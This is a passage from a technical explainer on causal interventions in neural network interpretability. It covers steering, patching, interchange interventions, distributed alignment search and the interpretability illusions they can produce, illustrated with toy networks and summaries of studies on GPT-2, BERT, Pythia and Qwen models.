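and answers "red cube" if y is positive.

| Picture | State (h₁, h₂) | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | Yes |
| Red ball | (0.94, 0.34) | −0.52 | No |
| Blue cube | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | No |
| Blue ball | (0, 0) | −1.80 | No |

Changing blue to red always moves the state by d = (0.94, 0.34), and changing a ball to a cube moves it by the perpendicular vector (−0.34, 0.94), so neither activation represents colour alone.

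### Erasing and steering

One way to erase colour is to subtract the state's component along d:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

For the red cube, this gives (−0.34, 0.94), which is the state for a blue cube. The edit has set the colour to blue instead of removing it, because blue is 0 in this network. Setting the component to its average, 0.5, is more neutral. Both cubes then have a y of −0.56, so the answer no longer depends on colour.

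In a real network, a linear probe may still be able to read a property after one direction is removed. Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until linear probes fail. Removing many directions can also damage other information, so a researcher needs to compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

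A network may still use a property even if erasing it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that ablations can fail because redundant pathways compensate. It calls this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour. Erasing the property in several places at once can help detect such redundancy.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the state, h′ = h + αd. With α = 1, the blue cube's state becomes the red cube's and the answer changes to yes, while the blue ball's state becomes the red ball's and the answer stays no. Both results fit the claim that d represents red. With α = 1.5, y for the blue ball rises to 0.12, and the network classifies it as a red cube. No picture produces that state, so we can't use this answer to learn how the network handles pictures. *Addressing divergent representations from causal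 interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments with much stronger steering, which multiplied feature values by up to 15.

Steering results also need controls. When Murphy and Brostow steered image classifiers with directions translated from language models, they compared the effect with that of the classifier's own direction and checked how much the steering also affected closely related classes. Without the second check, they could not have told whether a direction was specific to one class or steered towards similar classes in general.

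### Copying a whole state

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt, stores one component's activations, and inserts them while the model processes the second. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component matters for recalling where the landmark is.

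A patch is informative only if it leaves some activations unchanged. In the red-cube network, copying both activations always gives the other picture's answer, because the output depends on nothing else. The same is true of copying every position in a transformer layer, provided the two prompts line up token by token. Copying a single position does test whether the network uses the information there, although if the output doesn't change, that may only mean that the relevant information is elsewhere in that layer.

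A successful patch also doesn't identify which property mattered, since it transfers every difference between the two states. If one picture shows a red cube and the other a blue ball, the patch's effect could come from colour, shape or both.

### Swapping only the colour

An interchange intervention replaces only the part of the state that supposedly carries one variable. For a single direction of length 1,

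h′ = h + d(d · (h* − h))

where h is the state being edited and h* is the state from the other run.

The network answers no to both a blue cube and a red ball. If d carries colour, swapping colours between the two runs should turn the first into a red cube and the second into a blue ball, so the answers should be yes and no. The edited states, (0.60, 1.28) and (0, 0), give those answers. Patching the whole state could not produce a yes, because neither original run gave one.

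Swapping h₁ instead of the component along d seems to work for the blue cube too, since y again becomes 0.08. More pairs reveal the difference:

| Picture | Colour taken from | Predicted answer | After swapping h₁ | After swapping along d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | Red ball | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blue cube | Red cube | Yes | No | Yes |
| Red cube | Blue ball | No | No | No |
| Red ball | Red cube | No | No | No |

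Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Over all 16 ordered pairs of pictures, including each picture paired with itself, it is 15/16 for h₁ and 16/16 for d. The score for h₁ is less impressive than it looks, because a network that always answered no would score 12/16.

The DISCOVER edits that moved a word from object to subject were similarly precise. Sabri and colleagues made another precise edit when they swapped the spatial part of a query in a vision transformer, which moved one head's attention from one person to another. Later heads still favoured the first person, but this null result doesn't show that the spatial information goes unused, because other heads could still have supplied it.

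### Causal abstraction

The red-cube network seems to follow a simple algorithm: determine whether the object is red, determine whether it is a cube, and answer yes if both are true. Causal abstraction makes such a claim precise. It matches each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's state, then requires every change to a variable to have the same effect as the corresponding change to the state. Comparing the algorithm's answers with the network's on ordinary inputs isn't enough, because many algorithms would give the same answers.

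Researchers rarely know in advance which part of a state matches a variable. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it:

1. Write down the algorithm, and choose a variable, a layer and a number of dimensions k.
2. Collect pairs of inputs. For each pair, use the algorithm to work out the answer after a swap of that variable.
3. Rotate both states with a matrix R, swap the first k coordinates, rotate back and run the rest of the network.
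4. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network gives the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights stay frozen.
5. Measure interchange accuracy on new pairs.

In the red-cube network, a rotation of 20 degrees puts colour and shape on separate axes.

Geiger and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) match, but (A, B, C, C) doesn't. The proposed algorithm first decides whether the objects in each pair are equal and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, compared with 60% for a search over groups of neurons. An alternative algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object scored about 50%, no better than guessing. These scores are the best of three runs, and the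 researchers measured them on the pairs used for training, so they don't test step 5.

A subspace can get a perfect score even when we are wrong about what it represents. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, with 100% accuracy. But they could split this subspace into one part for each word's identity with 97% to 98% accuracy, so BERT had apparently stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same split failed on the network for pairs of objects, which suggests that this network does represent equality.

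### States the network never produces

All these tests assume that the network could plausibly have reached the edited state. Grant and colleagues show how easily swapping coordinates between states can violate this assumption. Suppose a network's states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, this happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

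In tests, mean differences, sparse autoencoders and a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) each produced edited states that differed from natural ones by more than natural states differed among themselves.

Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are invalid. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, at least for claims about the final output. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. They suggest adding a term to DAS's training that keeps edited states close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, the added term reduced the shift without lowering interchange accuracy.

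### A dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues constructed a misleading case with three hidden units. Their network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and computes y = 2h₂ + h₃, so its output always equals its input. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is always 0, and only the third passes x to the output.

Suppose the input is 1 in this run and 5 in the other. Swapping the component along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units, changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had transferred the input, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The difference between the runs came from the first unit and affected the output through the second.

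They then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on which name comes first, but that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. DAS still found a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the order of the names. Swapping the activation along that direction between prompts reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the MLP's whole activation increased it by 8%.

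The MLP's output matrix maps at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activations to zero. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. That part alone had no effect, so most of the original effect depended on combining it with the rest of the direction, as in the three-unit network.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection is partly convincing for the three-unit network because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its axes makes the illusory direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, it is more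 reasonable to call the direction illusory, because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a learned part of a state can do more than the whole state. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the effect of a small change in each activation. For small changes, patching the whole state changes the output by w · Δ, and swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

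(w · d)(d · Δ)

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. If Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1), the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and the one perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21. If w is (0, 1) instead, as in the dormant pathway case, the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

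DAS usually learns directions by making the desired answer as likely as possible, which rewards this kind of excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in Qwen2.5-0.5B with a film review: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The other run's review had the opposite sentiment. They measured how far each edit shifted the odds between "great" and "terrible", on a logarithmic scale where replacing the whole input gives 1. The last row comes from a different sentence, about a doctor:

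| Where they edited | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | About 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The whole-state figures are generous estimates, because the researchers also patched each state together with another part of the sentence and counted what it added. At "cherished", the learned direction still has more than eight times the effect of the whole state. Nearly all of the direction's effect disappears when the attention weights can't change, so it works mainly by altering attention.

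The difference of averages and the average gradient served as controls because neither direction comes from training an intervention. Across six small models, replacing the state along these directions had 0.88 and 0.93 times the total effect of replacing the whole state, but using the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. Changing DAS's training target also removed most of the excess. At the last state before the output, the usual target gave median effects of 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model. When DAS was instead trained to match the effect of replacing the input, its effect came within a median of 3% of that target.

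Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of changing the whole state alongside the effect of changing each learned direction. If the learned direction has a larger effect, the excess isn't additional evidence that the network uses that state. If changing the whole state has no effect, the learned direction's effect isn't evidence of use at all. This check compares only the sizes of the effects, so a direction that passes could still represent the wrong variable.

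### Detecting the wrong mechanism

An intervention can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and in an ordinary model nobody knows which successes happened this way. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. After an intervention succeeded, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and check whether it still worked.

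They first tested whether distance from natural states could identify these false successes. They scored each distance measure by how often it placed a false success farther from natural states than a genuine one, where guessing scores 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures scored 0.21 to 0.46, so the false successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. This is a problem for any remedy that only keeps the edited state close to natural ones.

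Their own test restricts each MLP neuron downstream of the edit to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A version that also checks combinations did better in most of these cases.

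DAS readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, pathways that pushed neurons outside their ranges supplied most of the preference in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural states in later layers reduced this share from nearly 100% to under 5%. These results show that DAS will use such a pathway if there is one, but they do not measure how often ordinary models contain one.

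In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on subject–verb agreement, but only when the researchers barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

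DAS uses a rotation, which assumes that each variable occupies a flat subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a variable might lie along a curve or have a more complicated form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without some limit on the form a variable can take, almost any network can match almost any algorithm that solves the same task.

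The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different states, which Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes realistic for language models. It also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has a state that can produce it. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify both inputs from their states and make the swap produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map itself carries out the algorithm, so we learn nothing about the network from the match.

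Sutter and colleagues also tested this with flexible maps trained in the same way as DAS. On a task like the one about Mary and John, the maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in Pythia models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that can't do the task. Even the conclusion about where a variable is can depend on the map. In the network for pairs of objects, information about equality had seemed to become hard to manipulate by the third layer when linear maps were used, but flexible maps scored almost perfectly in every layer.

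One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose with the model's own accuracy during training, as one would hope. But Sutter and colleagues recommend this limit only when there is independent reason to think the feature is linear. Linear maps can also exploit random structure. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks, it failed in small ones, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input.

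Another reply is to test the map on new inputs, as with the probes tested on new combinations or styles. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy was low, so it hadn't learned a general way to swap the variable. New sentences with the same names would have been a weaker test. But testing on new inputs doesn't solve every problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on prompts from a set of factual tasks that it hadn't seen in training, and the learned directions still had a larger effect than replacing the whole input in 223 of the 224 cases where any single direction could.

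Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is a separate check. It would have revealed the perfect scores on random Pythia models. Testing only on new names might have missed them if the map had happened to generalise.
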